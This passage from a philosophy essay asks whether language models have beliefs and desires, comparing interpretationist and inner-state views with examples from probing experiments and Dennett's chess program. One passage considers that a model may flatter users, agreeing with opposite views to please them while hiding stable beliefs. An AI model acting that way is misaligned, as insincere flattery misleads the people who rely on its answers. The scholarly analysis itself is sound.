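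The reply is too easy if every change of wording in the first message creates a new agent, because then no amount of variation could count against the claim that each agent has stable desires. The claim has content only if the agent in a given conversation keeps pursuing its aim when circumstances change. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a relevant experiment by Mei and colleagues, which used a game where one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. After playing the part of the person who accepts or refuses, GPT-3 tended to make more generous proposals, while GPT-4's stayed the same. GPT-3 may have learned what the other player might refuse and wanted to avoid a refusal, or the earlier text may simply have shifted its behaviour. We can't tell which from the offers alone, because the experiment did not measure what the model expected the other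 player to accept.

Their second reply is that a single stable aim, such as pleasing the user, explains the varied behaviour. A waiter who agrees with opposite political views at two tables has the same aim at both. On this account, contradictory answers are evidence of insincerity, and the model may have stable beliefs that it doesn't express.

This explains flattery well and makes a testable prediction, that the answers should follow information about what the user would like and ignore everything else. It explains less well why a change of format should alter a model's account of its own life, unless users who ask for flowers want a different account. Researchers also risk describing the aim so vaguely that any answer would serve it.

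### The queen that comes out early

Interpretationists think a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them explains its behaviour well enough, even if nobody has found those states inside it. The standard illustration is Dennett's chess program, which is said to want to get its queen out early. Ascribing that desire helps an opponent predict the program's moves, even if it brings its queen out early only because of other features, such as a rule that favours positions in which the pieces can reach many squares.

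Fodor wanted an inner state that causes the moves. For Dennett, it is enough that ascribing beliefs and desires predicts the moves, but according to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, interpretationists like him also require the ascription to explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or a designed device would. This rules out thermometers, because the expansion of liquid with heat explains a thermometer's readings better than a desire to report the temperature does.

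Goldstein and the philosopher Harvey Lederman have applied interpretationism to the question of what ChatGPT wants. An interpreter compares hypotheses about the chatbot's aims, such as helping the user or staying in character, and accepts the one that best explains its behaviour as a whole. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald 2024) discusses a behaviour that seems to call for such an explanation, in which a model invents a name for a new thing and goes on using it. A photocopier only passes on what some author meant, but no author had used this name before. If the model has intentions, it can mean something by the name, as a person who invents a name does.

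Interpretationism has advantages for a system like this. It requires no theory of how activations work, and it applies the same standard to chatbots as to strangers. It also attributes beliefs generously. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that, on Stalnaker's definition, even a simple program that learns from rewards could have beliefs if it responds to changes in its surroundings in ways that serve its goals.

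Several sets of beliefs and desires usually fit the same behaviour, as they did with the umbrella, but further choices can narrow them down. Suppose someone changes the chess program's position so that moving a knight would open up more squares than moving the queen. If the program now leaves its queen where it is, wanting freedom of movement is a better description than wanting to have the queen out. An interpretationist can therefore use the same test as everyone else, changing one thing at a time. She stops when she has the best explanation of the behaviour, and doesn't ask what inside the system corresponds to it.

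### An inner state that does the work of a desire

To meet Fodor's condition, a system must have a particular state that represents its getting what it wants, and that state must combine with beliefs about how to get it. Accurate predictions of the system's behavior aren't enough. A chatbot's helpfulness might be a tendency that training built into its weights but that it represents nowhere, like the chess program's tendency to bring its queen out early. The chatbot could then help people flexibly and intelligently without having a desire to help.

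Kaye (1990), in *Three Studies in Naturalized Philosophical Psychology*, takes a less strict view. He criticizes the idea that having a belief means storing a representation explicitly, and proposes that it means being disposed to use a suitable representation in reasoning and decisions. If desires work the same way, a model could want to be helpful without permanently storing that aim, as long as a representation of it became active and affected the model's choice when it mattered. Dennett's chess program would still not count as wanting to get its queen out early unless a representation of that aim played some part in its choices. Millière and Buckner report that Chalmers suggests looking inside models for "generalized propositional attitudes", which would resemble beliefs and desires without sharing every feature of the human kind.

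Goldstein and Levinstein think the question should be easier for those who look for inner states than for interpretationists, because researchers can examine everything inside a model, while evidence from its behaviour is limited. Mazeika and colleagues have started to do this by training linear probes to read the value of an outcome from a model's activations. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as values fitted directly to those choices.

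However, these probes, like the probes for truth, may have detected something else, since people generally describe most of the outcomes a model chooses in pleasant words. To count as a desire, the state that a probe detects would have to affect the choice through the model's beliefs about how to get what it values. Mazeika and colleagues also changed models' preferences to match those of a simulated assembly of citizens, which reduced political bias and carried over to new scenarios. This shows that preferences can change together across many cases, but not whether the models have a separate state for each thing they value, which could change while their expectations stayed the same.

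Researchers have used probes to find a candidate for what a model values, but they haven't shown, by editing it, that it guides the model's actions. Editing the planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku does change what the model writes, but there is no sign of a desire behind those plans.

Researchers could usefully combine the two in Tagliabue and Dung's four rooms. They could look for the state that represents how much a model values letters about philosophy, lower that value, and see whether the model goes elsewhere while still describing correctly what each room contains. They could then restore the value and tell the model that the philosophy letters have moved. If the model desires philosophy, it should follow the letters to the new room, but it should stay where it is if the researchers lower the value before telling it about the move.
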